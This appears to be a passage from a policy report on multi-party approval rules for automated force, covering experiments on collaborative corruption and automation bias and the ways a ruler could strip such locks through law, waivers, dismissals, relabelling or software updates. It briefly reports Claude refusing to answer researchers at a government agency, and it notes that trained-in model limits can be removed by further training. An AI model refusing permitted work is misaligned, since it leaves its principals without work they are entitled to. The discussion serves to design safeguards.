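The odds given so far for quorums, officers and judges are mostly based on the assumption that each person decides independently. Experiments with people who decide together suggest that this assumption is too optimistic, especially when both gain by saying yes.

### Two officials and one bribe

The four-eyes principle requires at least two people to make a decision jointly, and many organisations recommend it to curb corruption. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) tested it on 192 participants at the University of Munich. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, worth five cents each, and the experimenter tripled the amount. The official could reject the money, or accept it and then choose whether to do the briber a favour. The favour earned the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and took 24 from the public,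 represented either by other participants or by a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

In half of the sessions, two officials decided together. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages. If they never agreed, the outcome counted as a refusal, so each official had a veto.

Officials who decided alone did the favour in 25 per cent of cases. Pairs did it in 47 per cent when each official received the full bribe, and in 42 per cent when they split it. With full bribes, doing the favour was both officials' first choice in about 24 per cent of cases, almost the same rate as for officials on their own. They disagreed at first in another 32 per cent. A firm veto would have blocked all of those, but the reluctant official gave way in 73 per cent of them, which roughly doubled the number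 of favours. When the pair split the bribe, the reluctant official gave way in 53 per cent of disagreements.

The messages suggest why. More than half of the 132 statements were about how to keep receiving bribes. Only 12 per cent mentioned harm to others, and someone usually answered those with an argument about money. Pairs also tended to turn down small bribes more often than individuals did, and they rewarded large ones more often. In Schickora's statistical model, the chance of a favour in return for a bribe of 9 units is 64 per cent for a lone official and 89 per cent for a pair with full bribes.

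An official who refused the favour at the last stage of this game had already taken the money, so refusing meant cheating the briber, which is not quite the same as being honest. Part of the increase in corruption therefore reflects pairs keeping their bargains more reliably than individuals did. That would still suit a ruler who had promised his approvers promotion. The sample is small, at 28 pairs of officials, and the role of persuasion is uncertain. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) found in a student experiment that letting two bribe-takers communicate had no significant effect on them. The result also depends on who has to agree. When the rule applies to the briber's side, it makes no difference in a one-off game but reduces bribes in a repeated one.

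### Pairs who lie for money

A countersigner usually sees the first signature before deciding whether to sign. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, built a dice game with the same structure. Player A rolls a die in private and reports a number. Player B sees the report, then does the same. If the numbers match, each player earns that many euros. Otherwise, both earn nothing. Honest players would match one time in six on average.

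Twenty pairs in Germany played twenty rounds each and matched 81.5 per cent of the time. People who played both roles alone matched 55 per cent of the time, so they also lied often, but less than the pairs. In another version, player B earned one euro whatever the dice showed, and the pairs matched 41.5 per cent of the time. That is about half as often, but still more than twice the honest rate. A fixed salary for approvers would probably help, but some people will lie just to benefit a partner.

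The result has held up in other samples. Weisel and Shalvi found much the same in Britain. In *Dishonest collaboration in an intergroup context*, van Lent, Verwijmeren and Bijlstra replicated it in three studies, two of them outside the laboratory, with 782 people in total. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, pooled 123 experimental treatments with 10,923 participants. They scored each group from 0, for honest reports, to 100, for the largest possible gain from lying. The average was 36, so groups as a whole lied far less than they could have.

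Dishonesty spread between partners. In the dice games where both players had the same incentives, 68 per cent of second players reported a match in every round when the first player always reported a six, compared with 26 per cent when the first player did not. *The bad consequences of teamwork* separates the effect of seeing a partner's report from the effect of sharing the profit. Participants who saw their partner's report but earned money only from their own were about as dishonest on average as those who had to match, so seeing someone else lie may be enough to spread dishonesty.

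For this reason, approvers should decide without knowing who has already signed. The devices that collect signatures could keep them sealed until everyone has answered or the deadline has passed. The first answer should also be final, because the Munich officials gave in when they learned that their partner disagreed and had to choose again.

Another problem is that a ruler might choose the approvers himself. When players in such games can choose their partners, liars look for other liars, while honest players often stay with a dishonest partner and profit from his lies. A ruler would want liars on the panel, but honest people who don't object would also serve his purpose.

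### From a few euros to a coup

Students who lie for a few euros may not be a good guide to officials who have to approve force. In some respects, the experiments probably make people look worse than they are. Leib and colleagues included only experiments in which nobody could catch or punish the liars. In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries and added a monitor who could report bribery. Bribery fell substantially because participants expected the monitor to expose it. Groups also behaved better outside the laboratory, scoring 13 on Leib and colleagues' scale in field settings and 47 in laboratories, although different kinds of people may have taken part.

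Most of the lies harmed only the experimenter, whereas an order to fire on a crowd has obvious victims. Groups scored about 17 points lower when their lies hurt other participants or a charity, but the drop was clear only in tasks where members reported at the same time. When one person reported after seeing another's answer, as a countersigner does, scores did not drop significantly, which is another reason to keep the signatures sealed.

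In other respects, the games put too little pressure on participants. A student who refuses loses a few euros, while an official who refuses may lose a career or put their family at risk. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s come closer to this kind of pressure. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In a standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest level. Only 4 of 40 did when two actors posing as volunteers refused to continue. When someone else pressed the switch and the volunteer only helped with the test, 37 of 40 continued to the end.

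The last result is worrying because an approver only signs, while the machine does the rest. Some of Milgram's volunteers doubted that the shocks were real, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the differences between versions of the experiment are large. They suggest that approvers are likely to go along if they feel like assistants, and much more likely to refuse if they see someone else refuse.

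### Approving what a machine recommends

An approver's main evidence may come from software that has counted the crowd, looked for weapons and recommended a response. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking other information. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, used simulated flight tasks to test whether a second person reduces this bias. Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the automation failed to report, and as likely to follow a wrong instruction that other instruments contradicted. Training about the bias reduced the wrong actions but not the missed problems.

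Mosier, Skitka and colleagues repeated the test with professional airline pilots in 2001. Crews again did no better than pilots flying alone, and this time training did not help either. After a false engine-fire warning, some pilots remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. A key-holder who approved an attack might likewise remember seeing a gun that was never there.

These experiments used much simpler automation than current AI. In a more recent experiment, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown images and decide whether to fire a simulated missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds. Each participant decided alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second person would have resisted.

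Reporting from the war in Gaza also suggests that approval can be hasty. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had often spent about 20 seconds on a target marked by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military rejected this account and said its analysts examine targets independently.

A second approver who looks at the same recommendation on the same screen is likely to make the same mistake as the first. It might help to show one approver the raw video and record their opinion before showing them the software's recommendation. This takes longer, and it is harder to justify when the software is accurate, because an approver who has seen the software be right 99 times will find the hundredth check tedious.

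### When another guard makes things worse

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, questioned the value of extra guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Engineers add backups on the assumption that they fail independently, but the same cause can disable several at once, and a backup can cause a disaster of its own. A spare jet engine helps if another engine stops, but it can also explode, just as an extra guard may turn out to be a thief.

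The same can happen with key-holders. In the earlier example, a 3-of-5 rule let 5.8 per cent of abusive orders through. Adding two equally honest members while leaving the threshold at three raises the figure to 14.8 per cent, because the ruler has more people to ask. A 4-of-7 rule would let 3.3 per cent through.

Sagan's second concern is that guards become less careful when they know that others are watching too. Suppose a sole approver lets 20 per cent of abusive orders through. If adding a second approver makes both careless enough to pass 45 per cent each, together they pass 0.45 × 0.45, or just over 20 per cent, which is no improvement. In general, a second approver helps only if each person's error rate stays below the square root of the original rate. For three approvers the limit is the cube root, which is 58 per cent in this example. Carelessness therefore has to become quite severe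 before it cancels the benefit of adding approvers, if their errors are independent. Much less carelessness is enough if both approvers read the same false report.

People may also take more risks because they feel protected. A commander who doubts an order might forward it anyway, expecting the approvers to stop it, while the approvers assume he would never have forwarded a bad one. Sagan concludes that people should judge backups by how they change behaviour as well as by how often each part fails. He does not conclude that backups are useless.

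### Three officers on a submarine

The most famous example of an extra person preventing a disaster comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers in the Atlantic dropped small practice charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had no contact with Moscow, its batteries were running down, and it was extremely hot inside. In the popular version, three officers had to agree before it could fire the torpedo. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, said yes, but Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, said no.

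Witness accounts support only part of this story. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-interception team on board, recalled that Savitsky lost his temper, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo and shouted that they would sink the Americans even if they died themselves. According to Orlov, Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov doesn't describe a vote or say that Maslennikov wanted to fire. Some other veterans of the mission doubt that Savitsky gave the order to prepare the torpedo.

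Arkhipov described a different danger in a 1997 talk. He said that after B-59 surfaced, American aircraft flew low over it, fired near it and blinded the men on the bridge with bright lights. The captain, Savitsky, could have taken this for an attack, dived and used his weapons, but he didn't. The Americans later signalled an apology.

Arkhipov's presence may well have mattered, but it is unclear whether any rule gave him a veto. He had the same information as Savitsky, he was in the same danger, and nobody outside the submarine could see what he did. His advantage was his standing, since he was Savitsky's equal in rank, belonged to the brigade staff rather than the crew, and had earned other officers' respect by his conduct during a reactor accident on another submarine the year before. The case supports giving a key to someone who does not work for the person making the request. It can't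 show how often such people refuse, because cases where an officer goes along with a bad decision seldom become well known.

### What makes a refusal likely

An approver needs separate information to notice that an order is wrong. In the flight simulators, both crew members had the same instruments.

The approver's career also has to be separate, because checking on colleagues carries a social cost. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave people a chance to cheat on a task and assigned each of them a leader who could check their reports. People thought leaders who checked less often were more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them more in a later game with money. An approver who needs the goodwill of the president's staff will feel the same pressure to stop checking. The five key-holders from the earlier example differ a lot in both respects:

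| Key-holder | Separate source of information | Career independent of the president |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker of the parliament | Members near the building | Only if from another party |
| Opposition leader | Party members in the crowd | Yes |
| Senior judge | Little, unless someone represents the protesters | Yes, if the post is secure |
| Ombudsman | Complaints and a small staff | Depends on who appoints |
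| Chief of the armed forces | Military reports, probably the best | No |

Extra time helps only if approvers can use it to learn more about the situation. In Munich, officials with a veto had an extra minute, and they spent much of it hearing why they should give in. A better procedure would let approvers question the commander and a witness from the square, and would keep approvers away from colleagues who want quick approval.

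Personal liability gives an approver something to lose by saying yes. It has to apply to the signature itself, or the approver can blame the machine or the commander. But it is weakest when a coup looks likely to succeed. Suppose a signature would bring ten years in prison if the ruler fell and nothing if he stayed. The expected sentence is five years for an approver who thinks the ruler has an even chance of falling, but only one year for an approver who puts that chance at 10 per cent. Liability can also keep a frightened approver silent after signing. Leib suggests forgiving whistleblowers for their own part in the wrongdoing, and a law on automated force could forgive an approver who withdrew a signature and reported the pressure before anyone was hurt.

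Finally, others need to be able to see a refusal. In Milgram's experiment, two people who openly refused changed what most of the others did. On the night of the martial law decree in Seoul, officers who sighed and held their heads changed very little. Signatures can still be sealed during the vote so that the approvers decide separately. As soon as the vote closes, the system reports the number of refusals to the other approvers, the parliament and the soldiers who might have to act in place of the machines.

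Immediately publishing the names of approvers who refuse would make refusals more persuasive, but the ruler would also learn whom to arrest. If the panel is large, keeping the names sealed for a few days is a reasonable compromise. With only five key-holders, sealing gives little protection, because a ruler who sees four refusals knows that all but one of them refused, and he may know in advance which one will sign. The chief of the armed forces has the best information of the five but owes his position to the president, so it might be better to have him answer the other approvers' questions than to give him a vote.

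## Removing the requirement through law, waivers and appointments

A ruler who expects the approvers to refuse may find it easier to get rid of the rule requiring their approval than to persuade them. He can rewrite the rule, waive it, pressure the company that supplies the machines, replace the approvers, or describe the operation as something the rule doesn't cover. None of this requires an engineer. No state appears to have a multi-party rule for automated force that a ruler could remove, so the recent cases, which are mostly American, concern other safeguards.

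### Rewriting the rule

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The new text must promote AI systems that "respect the chain of command", and the secretary must review it every year. A classified annex was due by the same date. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a new text without publishing it, so outsiders can't tell whether review by three senior officials is still required.

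Military doctrine can change without being published. The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In a new chapter, the Pentagon anticipates systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it, and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The document is unclassified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

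Trump's memorandum also cancelled its predecessor, which President Biden had signed in October 2024, and the accompanying guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights. The new memorandum still forbids using AI to censor speech or carry out unlawful surveillance, but the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses its language on rights as lip service. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, point out that it makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI. This arrangement may restrain a careless colonel, but the president heads that chain of command.

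The obvious protection is a statute, which a president can't repeal alone. Of the two draft defense bills, only the Senate committee's would protect the directive's review process by statute. The House version defers more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association.

The president may be able to create the Autonomous Warfare Command without a new statute, despite what Vincent reports. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, an existing law lets him create the command himself and notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would still have to confirm its four-star commander, and the special budget powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. If this reading is right, Congress can bargain over the command's funding and leadership but not over whether it exists.

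A statute also offers little protection once the ruler's party controls the legislature. Sweden deals with this problem by requiring parliament to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. The US Constitution similarly delays changes to congressional pay until after the next House election. If changes to an approval rule had to wait in the same way, a president whose party had just won both chambers couldn't drop the rule until after another election. An ordinary American statute can't guarantee this delay, however, because Congress could repeal the delay along with the rule.

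### Waiving it

In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security revised its AI policy, Directive 139-08. MeriTalk reports that the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement of the policy, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS". The officer must coordinate with other officials, consider the circumstances and record the technical and operational reasons for the waiver. A waiver can't override a law, a regulation or government-wide policy.

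The policy still prohibits relying solely on an AI system's output to arrest or search someone. But the officer could waive that prohibition too, except where a rule outside the policy forbids the act. The Constitution still requires probable cause for an arrest, but it is much less clear that any other rule would apply to many uses of a drone over a crowd. The department runs the immigration and border forces, which often face protesters.

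Allowing waivers is defensible, since people who draft a ban can't foresee every case and no waiver of a prohibited use has come to light so far. But one official in the department can grant a waiver. In the earlier example, a 4-of-5 rule let through 0.7 per cent of abusive orders. If the ruler could also ask a single waiver officer who agreed 20 per cent of the time, his overall chance would rise to more than 20 per cent. A waiver should therefore need at least as many outside approvals as the order itself.

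A waiver should also expire and leave a record. Trump's memorandum allows waivers for contracts with companies that the government would otherwise drop. Each waiver lasts at most a year, and the head of the agency must report it in writing within 30 days. This is a sensible form to copy, except that the reports go to two of the president's own advisers.

### Pressing the supplier

Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used a version of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, built for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

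In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and some forms of surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

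The Pentagon held that the military decides how to use its tools within the law, and that no company should have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael also feared that Anthropic might disable or alter the model mid-operation. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander could reasonably object to this even if he trusted the company completely.

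On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The judge later observed that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential.

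Shortly before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to defense.

Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

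On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the two cases involved different statutes. The law in the California case requires a hostile motive. The majority in Washington read the other law as requiring only a reasonable fear that the product might fail to do its job, and pointed out that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had also considered that episode, noting that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The dissenting judge in Washington thought that both laws required malice.

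The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, though the appeals ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

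The appeals ruling gives reason to doubt that manufacturers will add approval locks on their own initiative. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a supplier might design a product to refuse tasks the Pentagon considers authorized, which is what an approval lock does. Trump's memorandum also discourages such locks, because it requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. However, the restriction mentions only companies and adversaries, so it doesn't clearly stop a court or a legislature from holding a key.

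A supplier would also make a poor key-holder, since nobody elected it and it depends on the buyer's money. Its refusal achieves little while competitors are willing to sell. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with it. The best protection is a law that requires the lock in every machine the state buys. A manufacturer who installs it is then following the law, and the government can't switch to one who leaves it out.

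### Replacing the key-holders

On 21 February 2025 Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, about sixteen months into a four-year term, without giving a public reason. The same evening Hegseth announced he was replacing the head of the navy, the air force's second-ranking officer and the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force. He later said he didn't think the lawyers were well suited to the job and that he wanted no roadblocks to the president's orders. Military lawyers advise commanders on whether orders are legal, so a lawyer who sometimes holds up an order may be doing the job properly.

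Four weeks earlier, Trump had dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, in an email that cited changing priorities. A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, but it did not require anyone's consent. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate anyone, partly because he could then have given notice and dismissed them again a month later.

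A fixed term limits how long an official can serve but does not by itself prevent dismissal. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. A key-holder therefore also needs protection from dismissal, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has become less willing to let Congress give that protection to officials who exercise executive power.

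This is a reason to choose American key-holders from outside the executive branch, but the Constitution may rule out members of Congress. Congress once gave a board of nine of its members a veto over the body that runs Washington's airports. The Supreme Court struck the board down in 1991 because Congress can't run things through a few of its members instead of passing laws. The same reasoning would threaten a scheme in which the speaker and an opposition leader held keys. Federal judges, who serve for life, and state officials look safer.

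Staggered terms delay a president who tries to gain control of the key-holders by appointing them. If five key-holders serve ten-year terms, with one ending every two years, and nobody leaves early, a president who fills the vacancies appoints two people in his first term. His third appointee, who completes a 3-of-5 quorum, arrives in the fifth or sixth year, during a second term.

Sharing the appointments between opposing parties lasts longer. Germany elects the judges of its constitutional court by a two-thirds vote, so the government usually needs some opposition support. In December 2024 parliament wrote the court's structure and the judges' twelve-year terms into the constitution, so a simple majority can no longer change them. It left the two-thirds requirement in ordinary law, which means a simple majority could still abolish it. Parliament also allowed one chamber to fill a seat if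 the other is deadlocked and fails to do so.

A deadlock matters less if machines stay locked by default. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, with no more than three for either party, and needs four votes for most decisions. A dismissal and two departures left it with three members in spring 2025, so it could no longer make those decisions. A ruler who emptied seats on a panel of key-holders in the same way would leave his own machines locked, unless he could fill the seats with temporary officials. The law should therefore bar acting officials from inheriting keys.

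A key-holder's key should start to work when the body that elects the key-holder certifies the result, with no signature from the ruler. Otherwise a formality can give the ruler a veto that nobody intended, as the swearing-in of constitutional judges did in Poland. In 2015 President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in judges whom the outgoing parliament had elected, then swore in the new majority's choices. The constitutional court held that three of the earlier elections had been valid, but those three judges never took their seats.

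### Calling it something else

A government can also avoid the requirement by relabelling the task, which leaves the rule and its key-holders in place. In Los Angeles in 2025, the administration described the troops' task as protecting federal staff and buildings, because using them to enforce the law would generally have been a crime. Judge Breyer ruled that September that the troops had set up perimeters, blocked traffic and controlled crowds, and that the military had told them a supposed constitutional exception allowed it. Appeals judges paused his order within days. Protection is hard to separate from law enforcement, since a soldier who protects agents during a raid also makes the raid possible. A drone that escorted police to a parliament's doors could likewise be classed as force protection.

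An exemption for force protection is useful on a warship, where the crew has no time to get authorization before shooting down a missile. It becomes dangerous when it applies wherever the protected forces go. The rule could limit the exemption to machines that stay at a fixed site and fire only at incoming missiles, shells and drones, never at people. Inspectors can check both conditions without having to judge the commander's intent.

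Most of the weapons a ruler needs against a crowd are labeled "non-lethal", although rubber bullets have blinded and killed people. The 2023 directive exempts non-lethal force from senior review only when it targets equipment, for example by jamming a radio. If the rewritten version dropped that limit, a machine that used tear gas on people could be exempt too. A better rule would require review for any physical force or obstruction aimed at people.

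The emergency label is the hardest to deal with, because some emergencies are real. A deadline for reporting afterwards, as in surveillance law, would come too late. An emergency bypass could instead let ten machines, already stationed at named buildings, act without lethal weapons for thirty minutes, or longer if a quorum approved. It would alert every key-holder and the public as soon as it started, and nobody could use it again until the approvers had reviewed its use. Without that review, a commander could restart the bypass every half hour, and twelve activations would have covered the whole night in Seoul.

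Even a short bypass could keep lawmakers out during a vote. A parliament's own security staff should therefore hold the emergency key there, so that the president can't invent an emergency at the building. The drawback is that if an attack lasts longer than thirty minutes and the approvers can't be reached, human police would have to deal with it until the approvers answer.

### Why a ruler would obey at all

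Judge Reyes found that the president had broken the law by dismissing the inspectors general, but they were not reinstated. For a rule to hold, someone has to punish a ruler who ignores it. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), by the political scientist Barry Weingast, models who might do so.

In his model a ruler faces two groups of citizens and can violate the rights of either. Each group then decides whether to resist or give in. If both resist, the ruler fails and loses power. If only one does, the violation succeeds and that group ends up worse off than if it had given in. The ruler therefore does best to attack one group and leave the other alone, perhaps giving it a share of the gains. The group he spares has no immediate reason to help the other, but it may do so if it expects to be attacked later and thinks the other group would help it in return.

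The groups must also agree on what counts as a violation, which is difficult when they want different things from the state. Weingast argues that a constitution can help by setting limits that both groups recognise in advance. A limit is self-enforcing when the ruler keeps to it because he expects everyone to react together if he doesn't.

In a simplified calculation with illustrative numbers, the group that the ruler spares loses 1 if it resists. If the ruler gets away with this violation, he attacks this group next with probability q = 0.5, and it would then lose L = 5. The other group resists with probability r, and joint resistance succeeds with probability s. Resisting is worthwhile for the spared group if r × s × q × L is greater than 1.

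| Situation | r | s | Expected benefit | Worth the cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed breach, human soldiers | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | No |
| Obvious breach, human soldiers | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Obvious breach, armed machines | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | No |

The first two rows show why a visible breach matters. People can argue for weeks about whether martial law is justified, but whether three of five key-holders signed is a yes-or-no question. A multi-party rule could therefore make it easier for each group to expect the other to act. In Seoul, Yoon declared martial law on live television, and the crowd outside the Assembly understood without legal advice that the soldiers were there to stop lawmakers from voting to lift it.

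The problem with automated forces lies in the last row of the table. Unarmed crowds rarely defeat an army, but they sometimes persuade it to stop. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent ones succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent, and defections by soldiers and police made success much more likely. An armed drone can't defect in that way. It can also record every face in the crowd, which makes resisting riskier. If the breach is obvious and the other figures are as in the table, resistance stops being worthwhile once its chance of success falls below 50 per cent.

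So Weingast's argument loses much of its force once a ruler can send working machines against a protest. It keeps some force as long as the ruler still needs people to run power stations, collect taxes and repair the drones, because those people can stop work. If the drones are still locked, the crowd faces human soldiers, and resistance has roughly the chance it always had. The best time to resist is therefore when the ruler changes the rule, issues the waiver or dismisses the key-holder, before he sends out any machines.

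This makes delay the most valuable protection, provided that notice comes with it. Suppose every change to the rule or the list of key-holders takes effect 90 days after a public announcement, and the old rule and keys keep working until then. In the Illinois case the first ruling took five days and the Supreme Court's took 80, so there would have been time for both. A 30-day delay would have covered only the first. People need both the delay and the announcement to respond to a change before it takes effect. Without an announcement, they could easily miss a change like the homeland security waiver, which MeriTalk describes as "quietly issued".

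Neither protection helps much if most citizens approve of the breach, as they may when a popular ruler turns on an unpopular minority. Statutes, judges and key-holders chosen by the opposition matter most then, because they don't depend on most citizens objecting. But a ruler who expects no resistance can also announce that an emergency has suspended the 90-day delay. To hold him to it, the machines would have to reject the new keys until the 90 days were up.

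## Removing the lock from the machines, or building machines without it

If a ruler declares the 90-day delay suspended, only the machines can still enforce it. But his government owns the machines, so it can open them and change their software, or it can buy others without the lock.

### Why a state is harder to stop than a thief

Unlike a thief, a ruler who wants to remove the lock has the drawings, the engineers and the time to do it. His defence ministry also has thousands of machines to practise on, and it can probably hire the people who designed the lock.

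*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes attackers who must hide their work from those who no longer need to. A company that cheats its regulator can involve only a few trusted employees, because any of them might talk. A state working in secret might use hundreds of specialists. A state that openly breaks its commitments could assign thousands of experts to the problem and then apply whatever they find to the whole fleet.

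A ruler planning a coup would probably have to hide any work on removing the lock from parliament and the press, so he could use only a few people. Once the coup had started, he could use many more people but would need results within hours. A good lock therefore has to withstand both a few people working in secret and many people in a hurry.

Limits that a developer trains into an AI model cannot replace such a lock, because whoever has the model can remove them with further training.

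### Who signs the updates

Every drone needs software updates, if only to fix faults, and it normally installs any update signed with its manufacturer's key. That signing key is therefore part of the root of trust. If the defence ministry holds it, the ministry can sign an update that removes the quorum check without asking any of the quorum's key-holders.

In January 2025, DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, stopped enforcing its geofences in the United States. For years these had kept its drones out of places such as airports and the area around the White House unless the pilot got them unlocked. DJI replaced them with a warning that the pilot could dismiss, and an ordinary update brought the change to drones that people already owned. DJI argued that the operator is responsible for obeying the rules. American regulators take the same position and had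 never required the geofences, so DJI needed nobody's consent to remove them.

DJI announced its change, but a government that signed its own software updates could lift a geofence around the capital overnight without telling anyone.

### Ukraine's missiles and Russia's codes

Ukraine once had the opposite problem, because it held nuclear weapons but not the codes to launch them. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,700 strategic nuclear warheads remained on Ukrainian territory. Russia took charge of all the Soviet nuclear weapons under the Minsk Agreement of 30 December 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance*. The Kyiv Post reports that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan kept a veto over the use of these weapons for as long as they had them. This was formally multi-party authorization, but Russia controlled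 the launch codes, so the veto depended on Russia keeping its promise to the other governments.

Ukraine announced that it intended to take operational control of the weapons. Russian officials replied that interfering with the command systems would be a direct military threat, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In April 1992 Ukraine absorbed the units that operated the weapons into its own army, according to Russia in Global Affairs.

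During the dispute, TIME reported an estimate by Russian officers that Ukraine would need six months to a year to break the codes. The officers also said that Ukraine was already trying. They presumably knew something about the locks, which gives the figure some weight, but they also had reason to alarm other governments, and the magazine does not explain how they calculated it. Nobody found out whether they were right, because Ukraine gave the weapons up and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

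The estimate covers only the codes, and Ukraine also had problems with maintenance and loyalty. Emergency maintenance on a warhead had to take place at the manufacturer's site, and the Russians worried that the missiles were deteriorating because Ukraine no longer let their engineers service them. RFE/RL reports that in the first months of independence, parts of the military were still linked to Moscow, and soldiers sent tactical weapons away because their officers told them to.

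A ruler who wants to unlock his own drones has fewer of these problems, because the mechanics already work for him and he may well own the factory. If Ukraine needed six months, he would probably need less time to remove a lock of similar quality.

### Britain's trust in its officers

For decades, Britain's own nuclear bombs had no coded locks. The BBC programme Newsnight revealed in 2007 that crews had armed them with a simple key, like the one for a bicycle lock, until the air force retired the last bombs in 1998. The government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, had recommended coded locks in the 1960s. The navy objected that it would be "invidious to suggest" that senior officers might defy their orders. British submarine crews can still fire their missiles without a code from shore, partly because an attack might destroy everyone who could send one.

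No British officer is known to have abused this trust, so the lack of a lock need not lead to disaster when reliable people handle the weapons, but an automated fleet has far fewer such people. Britain also kept the bombs' protection secret, and the public learned how it worked only nine years after the bombs were retired. Citizens might likewise wrongly assume that their government's drones have locks.

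### A lock that its owner cannot change alone

In 2025 a group of researchers published a design for a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a lock that is meant to hold even if the state that owns it tries to break it. It is for the chips that train and run AI in data centres, and its main purpose is to let rival states check each other's promises.

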